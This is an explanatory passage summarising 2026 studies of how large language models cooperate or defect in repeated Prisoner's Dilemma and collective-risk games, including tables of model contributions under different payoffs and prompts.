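A language model that can read the payoffs in its prompt has an easier task, since it only has to notice that they have changed. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) tested this in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They asked each model what it would do in the first round and after each possible result of the previous round, repeated each question 50 times, and used the answers to reconstruct the model's strategy.

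In one experiment, R was 10, S was 0, T was 10 + x and P was x, where x is what a player gains by defecting. The researchers raised x from 0 to 10. GPT-5 cooperated less as x rose and nearly always defected when it was very high. Gemini 2.5 Pro also became less forgiving. At every x below 10, Claude Sonnet 4 defected only if its partner had just exploited it, and then cooperated again.

In long games, a partner does better by always defecting against Claude's strategy than by cooperating once x is above 5. Constant defection gets the partner 10 + x and x in alternate rounds, for an average of 5 + x, compared with 10 for mutual cooperation. Claude also kept this strategy when the chance that the game would end after each round rose from 1 to 50 percent, although a higher chance of ending makes retaliation less of a threat.

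Llama 3.3 70B didn't change its strategy with the chance of the game ending either, but its strategy was never to cooperate again after a defection, which kept cooperation worthwhile even when that chance was 50 percent. A fixed strategy can thus remain correct across a wide range of games if it is strict enough. Pal and colleagues asked the models to answer with a single letter and no explanation, and the models might have adjusted more if they had reasoned in writing.

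Payoffs can also change without changing the game. Huynh, Duy-Minh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, multiplied every payoff in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma by 0.1, 1 or 10. This doesn't change any best response. It also doesn't change the two thresholds for a prosocial weight or those for *homo moralis*, because they depend only on ratios of payoff differences.

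The share of games in which a model appeared to defect constantly fell from about 39 percent at the lowest stakes to 18 percent at the highest. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku changed their play a lot, while Mistral Large hardly changed. In three smaller models, cooperation first rose with the stakes, then levelled off or fell when the payoffs became very large.

The researchers contrast this with an evolutionary model, in which constant defection rises to about 97 percent at the highest stakes. Players in that model copy whoever earns more, and larger payoffs make them more likely to copy someone who earns only slightly more. A rational player who cared only about the listed payoffs would instead ignore the multiplier. The payoffs in this experiment were penalties, so the language models may have treated a larger number as a sign of a more serious situation. That can be sensible outside a game,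 where high stakes often have consequences that the payoffs leave out.

The most demanding test changes the payoffs enough to reverse the right choice. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had six copies of a model play a game about preventing a shared disaster. Each player starts with 40 units and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, there is a probability p that all the players lose what they have left. If they reach the target by contributing equally, each keeps 20 units. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average. The group should therefore contribute nothing when p is below one half and reach the target when p is above it.

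These are the average contributions per player over the whole game. The first column of results uses the original prompt, which doesn't state the players' goal. The other columns use a neutral prompt, which states that only the player's own payoff matters.

| Model | No goal, p = 0 | Own payoff, p = 0 | Own payoff, p = 0.1 | Own payoff, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
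| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

With the original prompt, four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk. Contributing then helps nobody, so neither concern for others nor caution can explain it. The prompt said that the group "must" reach the target, but switching to neutral wording without stating a goal made little difference. Stating the goal nearly eliminated these contributions for Claude and Gemini, so those two models could identify a pointless contribution when told what to achieve.

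Most of the models did not weigh the risk even when they knew the goal. Claude and Gemini contributed about 20 units whether the risk was 10 or 90 percent. A very risk-averse player might do the same, but when the researchers asked separately which plan had the higher average payoff, both models mostly answered correctly for each level of risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna's contributions moved clearly in the right direction when it knew the goal.

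The models responded much more to how their partners played than to changes in the payoffs. In games with scripted partners who always contributed a fixed amount, the partners' behaviour explained 69 to 92 percent of the variation in what four of the models contributed. The level of risk, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5 percent, whereas it would have explained half for a player who always chose the best response. These results come from one game and one model per company, and the versions of Qwen3 and Grok tested don't reason before answering.
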